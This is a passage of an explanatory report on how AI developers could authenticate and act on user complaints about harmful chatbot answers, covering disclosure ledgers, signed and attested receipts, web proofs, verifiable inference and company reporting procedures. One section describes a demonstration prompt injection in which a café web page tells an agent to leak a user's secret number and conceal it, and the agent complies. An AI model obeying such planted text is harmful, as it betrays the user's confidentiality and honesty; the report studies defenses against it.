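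CORDE runs the chatbot in one TEE and a ledger in another. When the model wants to search the web, for example, the chatbot program first sends the query to the ledger. It sends the query out only after the ledger confirms that it has stored the record. CORDE doesn't count an encrypted answer to the user as a disclosure, so the ledger doesn't record ordinary replies.

The operator runs the ledger and might try to hide an entry, so the ledger numbers each user's entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. When a user requests their entries, the ledger signs a statement containing the latest number and a random value that the user has just supplied. If the latest number is 12 and the user receives only 11 entries, one is missing. The random value stops the operator from replaying an older statement that ended at 11.

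A dishonest operator could also keep two ledgers, one for the real disclosures and a clean one to show users. Both would pass remote attestation because both would run the right software. To prevent this, each ledger has its own signing key. Before sending any data, the user's device checks which key the chatbot's ledger has, and later accepts only records that this key authenticates.

#### An investigation without the secret

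Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with an invented incident. A user gave an AI agent a confidential reference number and told it not to send the number to outside services. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to open another address with the reference number in it and not to mention this. The agent obeyed and told the user only that the café was open from 7 am to 7 pm.

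CORDE recorded the outgoing request, including the secret number in the web address, before sending it, but did not prevent the leak. The user's report to the provider named the conversation and the suspicious address but left out the number.

The provider then put its questions to a second AI agent, which ran inside the TEE and could read the saved conversation. The agent traced the instruction to the café's web page and concluded that sending the number was unauthorised. In its report, it replaced the number with "[REDACTED]". CORDE declared the report before releasing it, so the user could read exactly what the provider had received.

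This is the closest any of these systems comes to what a victim of a harmful answer needs. In principle, a similar agent could look up what the chatbot had said about salt and tell the developer whether it matched the complaint, without revealing the rest of the conversation. Shiina and colleagues did not test this. The agent could do this only if the service had kept the conversation. CORDE keeps conversations in encrypted form, with keys that never leave the TEEs.

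The demonstration relied on the language model to follow an instruction to leave out confidential values, and nothing in the system guaranteed that it would. If the model had included the number, CORDE would have recorded the mistake and sent the report anyway. The reliability of the findings also depended on how well the model interpreted the conversation, whereas a franking check requires no interpretation.

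CORDE also differs from franking in letting the provider decide when to investigate. In the demonstration, the provider acted on a complaint, but CORDE's rules require only that it declare whatever it extracts. A provider could question the agent about a conversation nobody had reported, and the user would learn of it only by checking the ledger. Meta can't do the equivalent on Messenger without the recipient's help.

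#### What it costs and what users must trust

The researchers measured CORDE's overhead with AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran 723 tasks twice, once with CORDE and once in a similar TEE without declarations. They removed random variation from the model's choices, so the agent took the same steps both times. The agent used Qwen3-32B, an open model, on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

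| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Tasks completed correctly | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
| Calls to outside services per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Average time per declaration | – | 0.043 seconds |

CORDE added 0.44% to the average time. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, but it failed on the same ones in both runs, so the declarations weren't the cause. The increase is a small percentage partly because the model was slow. Each declaration takes about the same time whatever the model, so with a model ten times as fast, the same delay would be roughly 4%, which would still be hard to notice.

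The researchers also compared the ledger with an independent record of what the outside services had received. All 13,402 requests had a matching entry. In a separate test, the ledger handled about 877 declarations a second, enough for some 7,300 such tasks running at once. A larger service could divide its users among several ledgers.

These results show that the software worked as intended in the tests. Whether users can rely on it depends on several assumptions:

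- The hardware keeps the operator out, and its maker attests honestly. Shiina and colleagues exclude attacks based on timing and other side channels.
- Someone competent has examined the software. Users can read the code themselves, if the provider publishes it, or rely on an auditor.
- The provider avoids misconduct that leaves evidence. It could, for example, declare a coded message that only it can read, and the record would be complete but meaningless to the user.
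- Enough of the ledger's machines keep running. If too many fail at once, the keys are lost and users can no longer retrieve or verify their old records.

The third assumption is the most questionable. The ledger deters a provider only if users look at it, and a typical AppWorld task would give them 18 or 19 entries to read. Most people would probably never check unless something had already gone wrong.

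### Who should hold the evidence

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed largely over what private chatbot services should keep and disclose. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade publication's report on Private Safety Processing, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold only the alert. Gogia added that zero data retention moves the work of collecting evidence to the customer rather than removing it. By November, Anthropic had moved a long way towards OpenAI's position.

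The case for keeping records is that some harms can't be investigated without them. If a developer, like the doctors in the bromism case, has no record of the conversation, it can't tell whether its model has a dangerous fault or the patient misremembers. It may then leave a real fault uncorrected, and other people may receive the same advice.

The privacy objection is that records kept for safety can also be used for other purposes, such as the court cases that the Washington Post described. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and very few of these conversations will lead to a complaint. Keeping them all so that the developer can check those few exposes every user. CORDE's encrypted histories reduce this exposure but may not end it. A court could presumably order the provider to question its investigating agent, although the user would at least find the agent's answer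 in the ledger.

The two arguments concern different records, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic and OpenAI want to monitor many conversations to find people who misuse their models, which requires data that those people would never volunteer. Checking a complaint requires only one conversation, which the user who complains is willing to hand over. A company could give up the records it uses for monitoring and still check complaints if it could recognise its own model's output in a user's report.

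Moving the evidence to the business customer works reasonably well when that business is the one complaining. A bank that receives a bad answer has its own logs, staff who can search them and a contract with the developer. The arrangement works badly for the bank's own customers, because if its chatbot gives someone ruinous advice, the bank holds the log and may be liable for the advice. On WhatsApp the user does hold the conversation, but a forger could alter it on the phone.

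## Proving that a service produced a given text

A developer that keeps no conversations can still check a report if the user holds evidence that only the service could have created. Researchers and companies have published several ways to create such evidence. Someone reporting a harmful answer mainly needs to prove what the service sent, but most of these methods were designed to show customers which model they are paying for. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints it tested failed a check of which model they were running.

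### Signed responses

The simplest method is for the service to sign each answer. In AEX, Guan's proposal, the service adds a signed field to every API response. The signature covers hashes of the request and the response. A user who keeps the request, the response and the signature can prove the exchange to anyone. If OpenAI had signed the bromide answer, it could have confirmed the man's report without keeping a log.

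Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party suspected of cheating. The objection is strong when a customer suspects the provider of swapping the model, because a dishonest provider can sign a false model name. It matters much less for a harmful answer. The man would have wanted to stop OpenAI from denying what ChatGPT told him, and OpenAI's signature would have done that.

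Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces, so AEX links the pieces in a chain of hashes. If *C*ᵢ is the *i*th piece, the service computes

*H*ᵢ = SHA-256(label ‖ *i* ‖ *C*ᵢ)

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*ᵢ)

The label is fixed text that marks the type of data. The chain starts from the request's hash, and the service signs its last value. Suppose an answer arrives in three pieces, "Bromide can replace chloride", "in some cleaning products" and "but never in food". A user who leaves out the last piece gets chain₂, which doesn't match the signed chain₃.

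A service can also sign checkpoints partway through an answer, so that users can verify the beginning if the connection fails. But a dishonest user could then cut everything after a checkpoint, including a warning, and the remaining text would still verify as the start of a genuine answer. The developer would see that the final signature was missing, but could not tell whether the connection had failed or the user had removed the warning.

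Outsiders could guess short texts from the hashes, so Guan suggests that the user's software add a random number to the request before hashing it. AEX doesn't add this number to the hash of an answer sent in one piece, so an outsider might still guess a very short answer.

If an operator between the developer and the user edits the answer, AEX lets the operator sign a receipt that links the hash of the developer's version to the hash of the edited one. The user then has the edited text but only a hash of the original, so a developer that had kept no records could confirm that the operator changed the answer, but not how.

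Guan tested AEX with a simulated provider, not a working language model. AEX doesn't prove which model wrote an answer, whether hidden instructions influenced it, or whether it is true.

Amazon Bedrock, a large AI service, can already authenticate one kind of text from Anthropic's Claude models after it has passed through a customer's software. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, Claude's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before an answer, comes with a signature field that contains the full thinking in encrypted form. When the customer's software sends the thinking back in a later request, the service uses this field to verify that Claude generated it. The field doesn't cover the answer, and AWS describes it as a way to continue a conversation, not to report one.

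### Signatures from sealed hardware

An ordinary signature ties a text to a key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can also tie the key to particular software. The program inside the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside, and the attestation covers both the software and a hash of the public key. Anyone who checks the attestation and then the signature on an answer knows that a TEE running that software signed it.

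Phala, a company that offers access to AI models through TEEs, runs a gateway server that forwards requests to a model and issues a signed receipt for each response. Phala's sample receipt contains the model's name, the time, and hashes of the request and response. It also records whether the gateway successfully checked the machine that ran the model. According to Phala's *Receipts and sessions*, receipts contain no prompt text.

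Phala's *Verify signature* describes the full check:

1. The user's software requests a fresh attestation from the gateway and obtains a list of the gateway's keys.
2. It connects only to a server that holds one of those keys.
3. When the answer is complete, it downloads the receipt and checks the signature.
4. It hashes the request and the response and compares the results with the hashes in the receipt.
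5. It downloads the gateway's evidence about the machine that ran the model and checks that too.

Without the last step, the user has to trust the gateway's information about that machine. The user also needs an independent list of approved software versions, because the attestation shows which program is running but not whether anyone has reviewed it.

Ordinary apps don't perform these checks. Copying the text from the screen isn't enough, because the hashes cover the exact data sent over the connection, including the formatting that separates the pieces of a streamed answer. The receipt may also disappear quickly. NanoGPT's *TEE verification* reports that similar receipts from a provider called RedPill were gone within a day in NanoGPT's tests, and warns that users can't verify an answer if the stream is cut off. A man who fell ill after three months could use such a receipt only if his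 app had saved it, along with the original data, on the day he asked.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a work in progress submitted to the IETF, proposes a standard format for such receipts and carefully describes their limits. A receipt with hashes of a request and a response doesn't prove that the model produced the response, because the program in the TEE could sign a prewritten reply. Ruling this out requires examining the program. The attestation also usually dates from when the program started, not from when it answered. The first version of the format covers the TEE on the main processor but not the one on the GPU, where most of a large model's computation runs.

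These gaps matter more to someone checking the model than to someone reporting an answer. If a company's approved software sent dangerous advice, the company has reason to investigate even if an engineer, not the model, wrote the advice.

#### Auditing a grant decision

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a public agency's use of a language model to help score research proposals. If applicants knew the exact scoring instructions, they could tailor their proposals to the model instead of doing good science. But rejected applicants, who may dispute the decision, need some assurance that the agency used the model and rules it had announced.

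In Bicakci's design, the TEE produces a signed bundle for each proposal:

bundle = *E* ‖ Sign(*E*), where *E* = {*H*orig, *H*can, *H*I, *H*O, *M*, *A*, *τ*, *O*}

- *H*orig is a hash of the file the applicant submitted.
- *H*can is a hash of the same proposal after software has removed hidden text and other material a reader can't see.
- *H*I is a hash of everything the model received, including the secret instructions.
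- *O* is the model's evaluation, and *H*O is its hash.
- *M* is a measurement of the model, the instructions and the software, and *A* is the attestation that vouches for it.
- *τ* is the time, which comes from an independent timestamping service.

The agency publishes a signed list of approved hashes in advance, so it can't change the rules afterwards without leaving a trace. Anyone with the bundle, this list and the hardware maker's certificates can check that the approved model and instructions were in place and that nobody has altered the evaluation. Checking the submission also requires the original file. The bundle contains the evaluation in readable form, but only hashes of the instructions.

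The part that handles the submitted file runs outside the TEE, so an auditor has to trust its log, although applicants who kept a copy of the file can check *H*orig themselves. Bicakci also points out a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved hashes. The bundle doesn't show that an evaluation was fair or correct, because a bad model passes every check if it runs exactly as announced.

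For a chatbot, the most useful element is *H*I, which would let a developer commit to its hidden instructions without publishing them. An auditor who later obtained the instructions could check that they were the ones used for a disputed answer. But Bicakci recommends storing every bundle, including the output, in a log that nobody can secretly alter. A chatbot service that did this would be keeping the answers it gave its users.

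### WhatsApp's transparency reports

Meta's Private Processing uses attestation, and WhatsApp can export a report of what a user sent to it and what came back. Meta's white paper lists 21 key fields:

| Part of the report | Fields | Signature described in the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Type of request, request number, time, app version, language and region, part of WhatsApp that made the request, time zone, country code of the phone number | None |
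| Conversation | Messages sent, type of conversation, name of the conversation, whether the user allows web searches | None |
| Answer | Private Processing's response | None |
| TEE | Hashes of loaded files that are the same for all users, attestation report, AMD's certificates | The AMD processor signs the attestation report |
| Public log | Cloudflare's signature, its time and serial number, encryption version, category of software | Cloudflare signs the software's hash and an image identifier |

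Cloudflare's signature confirms that Meta entered a certain version of the software in the public log. It does not cover the request or the response, and the same signature can appear in many people's reports.

The AMD processor's signature is tied more closely to the user's connection. The attestation report contains a hash of the TEE's public key and a hash of data that includes a random number from the user's phone. This can show that a genuine TEE created a key for a particular connection, but not what passed over it. Someone could ask Private Processing about the weather, export the report and replace the answer with advice to eat bromide, and AMD's and Cloudflare's signatures would still be valid.

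The white paper doesn't mention WhatsApp protecting the exported file in any other way, so it is unclear whether Meta could detect an altered response.

Even a genuine report may differ from what the TEE received, because it shows the latest available version of each message, blacks out messages that are no longer available and omits locked chats. The reports are also off by default. Meta designed them to let users and researchers check what leaves the phone and which software receives it, so they do little to help Meta verify a user's complaint.

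### Web proofs

All of these methods require the service's cooperation, but a *web proof* can show what a website sent without it. Because a user could make up saved TLS traffic, a web proof adds a *notary*, an independent server that takes part in the encrypted connection. The user's device and the notary each hold part of the key, so the user can't forge the website's messages alone. The connection looks ordinary to the website. The notary then signs a record of the session, and the user can hide parts of it before showing it to others.

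*ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets people ask ChatGPT or Claude questions anonymously. A volunteer, called a proxy, submits each question through their own account and sends back the answer. Since a proxy could invent answers, the system occasionally sends proxies test questions disguised as ordinary requests. It then requires a web proof of the conversation, made with the open-source software TLSNotary, and removes proxies that fail.

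A proof shows the website's address, the time and the text of the conversation. The proxy hides login details and anything else that would reveal the account. Anyone who trusts the notary can verify the proof. The notary and a proxy could together certify a false conversation, so Pham and colleagues assume that they don't collude.

The researchers ran ten audits at each of several distances from the notary. A proof took 102 seconds on average with the notary nearby and 130 seconds at 800 kilometres. Beyond that, the connection timed out. An ordinary question took about 15 seconds from start to finish. Because proofs are so much slower, ProxyGPT checks only a sample of conversations. The measurements used an early version of TLSNotary, so newer software may be faster, but even two minutes would be tolerable for someone reporting a serious injury.

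The timing of the proof is a bigger obstacle. In ProxyGPT, the proxy makes the proof after returning the answer, apparently by reloading the saved conversation. A ChatGPT user could in principle do the same months later, if the conversation were still in their account. But then OpenAI could look it up too, so the proof would mainly help convince outsiders such as a hospital or a court. If the service stores nothing, the user has to involve the notary while the answer is arriving, and few people would do that before knowing the answer was harmful.

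A web proof also may not show which model wrote a text. Allen and colleagues note that it can establish which site data came from, but not whether the data is correct. If the man had used an operator's chatbot, a web proof would have shown that the operator's site sent the advice, not that OpenAI's model wrote it. A user could also tell a chatbot to repeat a dangerous sentence word for word and then hide the instruction. The remaining text would be authentic but misleading, so a developer should be wary of a proof with hidden passages near the answer.

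### Proving that a particular model ran

*Verifiable inference* uses cryptography to prove that a given model computed an answer. Song's FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, does this without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment called model_id. This fixes the weights, the hidden instructions, the number formats used in the calculation, and the rule for choosing each token.
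2. The model answers as usual, while additional software records intermediate results.
3. After the answer, the provider commits to this record. A hash of the commitment determines which steps of the calculation it must prove, so it can't choose them itself. It then makes a zero-knowledge proof that those steps are correct.
4. Anyone with model_id, the request, the answer and the proof can verify it on an ordinary computer.

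The proof shows that the provider has a record of a calculation that leads from this request to this answer and is consistent with model_id. The record may contain errors, but the share of errors must stay below a public threshold, both in the calculation and in the choice of tokens.

If a share *σ* of the calculation is wrong, *k* random samples miss every error with probability (1 − *σ*)^*k*. For *σ* = 0.5 and *k* = 105, this is 2^−105. A provider that tried 2^64 times would have about a 2^−41 chance of getting a bad calculation accepted. Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups of steps, or 315 in total. Lowering *σ* to 0.1 would require 2,073 samples in total and 6.6 times the resources per proof.

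The default threshold of 0.5 suits Song's purpose, because a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model gets nearly everything wrong. It is far too loose to prove that a service produced a disputed sentence. The provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass, and changing one token might be enough to turn "never" into "always". Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the system's guarantees.

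Proofs also take a lot of computation. One for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU and filled 8 megabytes. That proof used 153 samples and a mode that needs a random number from outside the provider. A test on a model with 30 billion parameters took 1.49 seconds, but it covered only one of several kinds of check and made the relevant weights public. Song has not yet proved that the faster version of the system keeps secret everything it should.

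#### What the model computed and what the user saw

Even an exact proof of this kind that took little computation would not settle every dispute about an answer, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, all of them correct outputs of the same model. Suppose the man reports the bromide answer, and the developer responds with a valid proof for a sensible answer to the same question. The proof shows that the model computed the sensible answer, but the model could have computed both, and the proof does not show which one the man received.

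The provider could even create the sensible answer after the complaint. Song's proof shows whether the provider has a suitable record, but not when or on which machine it was made. Each exchange includes a random number from the user's software, which stops the provider from reusing an old answer. But the provider also contributes a random number, and Song doesn't try to stop it from testing many numbers until one produces an answer it likes.

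The proof is much more useful if the user receives it together with the answer. The man could then show that the model had produced exactly this text in response to his question, up to the permitted share of errors. He couldn't make a proof for an invented answer, because he doesn't have the provider's weights and secrets. The proof wouldn't identify him as the recipient, since anyone he forwarded it to could present it too. Anyone checking the proof, including the developer, would have to see both the question and the answer.

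### Watermarks and reruns

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a text. The developer slightly changes how often the model chooses certain words, and a detector given the pattern can later recognise it. Users need to save only the text. But a watermark shows at best that the model wrote most of a passage, not which question the passage answered. If a watermark survives light editing, someone can also reverse a sentence's meaning by deleting the word "not" without removing the watermark.

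Including the user's identity in the watermark would make the evidence stronger, but it would also let the developer trace any text the user copied elsewhere. Pham and colleagues treat watermarks as a threat for this reason. They suggest having another language model rewrite the answer to remove the watermark, though they didn't test this. If rewriting works, the absence of a watermark doesn't prove a report is false.

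Rerunning the prompt is even weaker evidence that the service gave one particular answer. If the model chose each of 200 tokens with a probability of 80% (a made-up figure), the chance of getting the same answer again would be 0.8^200, or about 4 × 10^−20. Fixing the random choices doesn't fully solve this because, as Tsyrulnikov notes, the calculations on the chips that run these models don't come out exactly the same each time.

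The person rerunning the prompt may also lack some of what the model received. Guan warns that services can rewrite prompts, shorten the conversation or change settings without telling the user, and that any of these can change the model's behaviour considerably. Song similarly points out that methods that repeat the calculation with the same random choices work well if the person checking has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, but customers of a closed model never have all three. The developer has the weights, but may lack the prompt and the seed if it kept no record of the exchange. It may also have replaced the model by the time the complaint arrives.

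Reruns are better for finding out whether a model has a fault. If 5 of 100 attempts produced advice to eat bromide, the developer would have good reason to fix the model, whether or not the man's screenshot was genuine. If none did, the model might still have the fault but show it rarely.

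## How developers receive and act on user reports

If the man with bromism had still had the exchange in his ChatGPT history when he fell ill, he could have pressed the thumbs-down button under the answer, tapped "Select an issue" and chosen "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form for reporting conversations, single responses and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users build.

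A button like this avoids much of the trouble with screenshots because the user points to an answer in their account instead of supplying the text, so the developer can presumably read its own copy. Claude and Gemini have similar buttons. None of the companies explains exactly how its button collects the text, and the method works only if the service still has the conversation.

### What a report sends to the company

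Users who rate an answer usually share more than that answer with the developer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on the entire conversation once a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, even if that user has opted out of training. For businesses that use its programming interface, OpenAI leaves feedback off until the account owner enables it. Members can then rate responses in the Playground, a page for trying out models, and share the conversation up to that point.

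When a user rates an answer, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* The copy includes any custom styles and preferences the user had set, which helps a reviewer understand why Claude answered as it did. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied that content into the chat. Anthropic applies the same five-year limit to feedback from its business products, where logs are normally kept for a much shorter time, so rating an answer can preserve evidence that would otherwise be deleted.

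Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it. This protects people who complain about a conversation on their health or marriage, but it also makes it harder for Anthropic to ask the user a question or report back. If a user returned two years later to ask about a complaint, the company might still have the conversation but be unable to tell whose it was. A franking stamp, by contrast, ties the text to the people involved.

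Google also attaches the conversation to any rating. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, this includes personal content that Gemini took from connected apps. Specially trained reviewers read the feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. It may use the material to develop its machine-learning systems. Users must sign in to rate an answer, and some people with work or school accounts can't add an explanation to their rating.

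Google and Anthropic treat connected apps in opposite ways, and each approach has a drawback. If Gemini gave dangerous advice because it misread a doctor's email, Google's reviewer could see the email and find the mistake, but the user would have to disclose the email to report the advice. An Anthropic reviewer looking at a similar failure might see only the bad advice. None of the three companies describes a way to leave private messages out of the attached conversation, which transcript franking would allow.

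Meta has published less about complaints. It offers a form for reporting a source or link that Meta AI used in a response, and its 2023 *Generative AI System Card* advises people to give feedback in the app if an answer concerns them. Meta does not explain in either place which part of the conversation is sent with the complaint. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers people's prompts to Meta's AI, the responses and any feedback. When a business uses Meta's AI to answer customers, Meta can see the chat and may use the messages and feedback to improve its AI.

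| Service | What goes with a rating | How long the company keeps it | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation may be used | No separate period given for feedback | Possible, even after an opt-out |
| Claude | The entire conversation, without raw content from connected services | Up to 5 years | Possible |
| Gemini | The conversation, with personal content from connected apps | Up to 3 years once reviewed | Possible |
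| Meta AI | Not explained | Not explained | Possible for feedback in business chats |

None of the four companies promises a reply to someone who rates an answer.

Incognito Chat, which runs on Private Processing, is the hardest case. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that conversations disappear by default and doesn't mention a way to report a bad answer. A user who wanted to complain would have to copy the text before it disappeared and send it to Meta, which would have no record to compare it with.

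### Links, email and bug bounties

A user can also turn a ChatGPT conversation into a web page with its own link. Anyone who opens the link can report the page without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. The man's doctors could have used such a link to read the exchange and report it. Because OpenAI hosts the page, it would have been better evidence than a screenshot. But the doctors would have depended on OpenAI to keep the page online, and OpenAI may disable the link after a complaint. A successful report could therefore remove the copy that outsiders had been able to check.

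Anthropic asks people to email it about safety problems. It has an address for users who receive wrong, biased or offensive responses, and its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* requests "enough detail for us to replicate the issue". An answer pasted without its prompt would be of little use for that. With an emailed report, Anthropic would have to find the conversation itself or take the sender's word for what Claude wrote.

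A separate Anthropic form accepts reports only of *universal jailbreaks* that elicit information related to biological threats. Universal jailbreaks are techniques that reliably get a model past its safety measures for many different harmful requests. Like Meta, Anthropic also runs a bug bounty programme. Anthropic's covers model safety and is listed among its *Safeguards* help articles.

Jailbreak reports need little authentication, because staff can try the technique themselves. The bromide answer is harder to check this way, because ChatGPT may have given it only once, in a conversation whose earlier turns only the user has seen.

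### After the report arrives

To handle a report thoroughly, a developer would check that the reported text is authentic, read it in context, try to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and fix the cause. Developers have published something about most of these steps, but very little about checking authenticity.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't explain how they authenticate a reported answer. When a user rates an answer, its presence in the user's account may be enough. When a user sends the text by email or form, an investigator could ask for the account name and the time, then look up the log. The companies have not made public whether they do this routinely or what they do when the log has expired.

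Google says that human review is necessary to identify and address problems raised in feedback, and in some cases the law requires it. Users can label an answer "Offensive / Unsafe" to help reviewers understand the rating. Google hasn't published the criteria its reviewers use, or how quickly they look at dangerous answers compared with merely rude ones.

Anthropic emphasises reproduction when it asks for detail. Neither Google nor OpenAI describes how it tries to reproduce a reported answer, how many attempts it makes or whether it uses the same version of the model. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts, ten independent attempts have only about a 5% chance of producing it (1 − 0.995^10), so a developer that stopped after ten would usually dismiss an accurate report.

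OpenAI has described how it judges reports in documents required by the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. In its account of 2024, OpenAI said it first checks content against its own terms and policies. If the content breaks none of them but someone has alleged it is illegal, the company assesses it under the applicable law. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* adds that reviewers sometimes move a report to a different category from the one the user chose, and close it without action if they find no violation.

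This procedure suits a website that hosts its users' posts. The actions OpenAI listed for 2024 include closing an account, disabling a shared link, blocking a search result and removing a GPT from its store. These actions restrict users or the material they publish or find, but don't change how ChatGPT answers a question. The man had posted nothing, and closing his account would have done little to help the next person who asked about salt.

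Developers do fix some problems in response to feedback. OpenAI's Model Quality team may review reported content and add filters to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. Google uses feedback to help Gemini avoid unsafe responses. If the bromide advice had come from a bad web page, a filter might have fixed it quickly, but a fault in the model itself could require new training and tests. Neither company says when a single complaint is enough to start that work, or promises to tell the person who complained when it is finished.

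### Standard reports for AI flaws

Software companies have spent decades working out how to receive reports of security flaws from strangers. Longpre and others (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI companies lag far behind them, and recommended three changes:

- **A standard report.** Researchers would describe flaws in a common format and follow agreed rules when testing, so that developers could reproduce and sort the reports more easily.
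- **Broad disclosure programmes.** Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise legal protection to researchers who act in good faith.
- **Shared infrastructure.** A report would reach every company it might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

The proposal relies on reproduction to show that a flaw is real and doesn't require cryptographic evidence. This is sensible for researchers, who can record the model's version and the exact prompts, repeat the test and count how often the model fails. An ordinary user who discovers three months later that an answer harmed him can't do any of this. A standard form would help him give the developer the right details, but the developer would still have to decide whether to believe them.

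Developers have visibly adopted only some of the recommendations, and those unevenly. Anthropic's jailbreak form and bounty programme meet part of the second recommendation, but only for a narrow class of flaws. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI still have separate reporting routes, each with its own categories, and the companies' instructions to users don't mention passing reports on to other developers.

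### How many reports, and what comes of them

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other data. It also lists 126,597 reports that OpenAI sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse material. These are the most prominent published figures, but they don't include how many people complained about an answer from ChatGPT.

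The data files that accompany OpenAI's Digital Services Act (DSA) reports count notices from EU users by the type of violation alleged. The period covered by the 2025 report included ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, so a notice may concern something other than text written by a model. OpenAI also warns that the files sort notices by the reporter's allegation, even when its reviewers decided that the problem was something else.

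The files also give handling times, which are easy to misread. For each broad category, OpenAI reports the median of the subcategories' median times, without weighting them by number of reports. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of 1 hour and another had 2 reports with a median of 99 hours, the published figure for the category would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI had handled about half of the reports within an hour.

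Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only some aspects of Claude's consumer service. Anthropic says the protections it trains into Claude apply to aspects of the service outside the law's scope. The report mentions user reporting as one part of Anthropic's system, but the enforcement it describes consists of blocking web addresses and acting against accounts, so it is not much use for learning what happens when Claude itself gives bad advice.

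#### A test with twenty reports

In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the reporting process as a user. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily answer, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. The answers came from GPT-5, which has since been superseded, and included fictional suicide notes and a five-day version of a 500-calorie diet.

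The next day the researchers used OpenAI's web form to report the 20 answers they considered most harmful, one at a time. They received only one reply over the following two weeks, after seven days. It didn't identify the report it was answering, mention any change to ChatGPT or explain how to take the matter further. OpenAI says in its account of its DSA procedures that users can challenge certain moderation decisions, but they can hardly do so without knowing which report the company has decided.

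The test was small, and all 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have grouped them and answered once. CCDH measured only replies, so OpenAI could have read every report and changed the model without writing to anyone. The test does show that a user may get no sign that a report was read. Authenticity was probably not the obstacle, since the researchers had real conversations in a real account.

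#### Incidents that became public

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at what companies did after their chatbots failed in public. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, and selected 68 harmful conversations whose text was available. Companies made no operational change in 69% of the incidents, patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%.

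These cases had drawn attention, and almost 90% of them had mainly damaged a company's reputation. Private complaints might get even less response. But a company can correct a model without announcing it, and the researchers could count only the changes that became known. The collection also covers many companies' chatbots, including Microsoft's Tay from 2016, so the percentages don't describe how any one developer treats reports today.

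### Are fabricated reports a real problem?

Conversations in the RealHarm collection needed credible evidence, which could be news coverage, a statement from the developer, or a screenshot consistent with the AI system and the reported failure. This rule is reasonable for researchers who can't see companies' logs, but a competent forger could make a screenshot that meets it. Le Jeune and colleagues didn't measure how many screenshots were false.

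No developer discussed here has published such a number either. Google's complaint about faked AI Overviews screenshots is still the clearest public example, but people were sharing those screenshots online, not sending them to Google as reports. The example shows that people invent AI answers to amuse or embarrass, but we can't tell from it whether they also file complaints about them.

Anthropic may, after a warning, stop processing notices from people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" ones. But an unfounded notice isn't necessarily forged. Someone might repeatedly report genuine answers that break no rule because they disagree with them. The number of people suspended would therefore not show how common fabricated reports are.

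People currently have little to gain from forging a report. The developer may never reply, and someone who wants to embarrass a company can reach a larger audience by posting the fake online. The incentive would grow if reports led to compensation or forced a company to withdraw a product, so the rate of fabrication could rise even if it is low now.

An honest user of a service without logs would need proof even if forgeries were rare, and a company with logs would gain little from such proof even if forgeries were common. The missing figures on how often forgeries occur matter most to a company deciding whether to build a verification system that it must maintain and its users will rarely need.

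### What the law requires

Article 16 of the DSA, the provision that deals most directly with user reports, requires services that host content to let people notify them electronically of material they consider illegal. The notice should explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location and include the reporter's name and email address, except in certain cases involving child sexual abuse. The reporter must also declare a good-faith belief that the notice is accurate and complete. The law doesn't require cryptographic or other technical proof of authenticity.

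If the reporter has left contact details, the company must confirm receipt and later explain its decision, both without undue delay. OpenAI offers a form for these notices and says that they may lead it to remove or restrict content. But the article fits ordinary chatbot answers poorly, because a private conversation has no public address, bad medical advice may not be illegal, and the DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided. Whether a reply written by the model counts as such information is debatable, and Anthropic's division of Claude into parts that the DSA covers and parts that it doesn't reflects this uncertainty.

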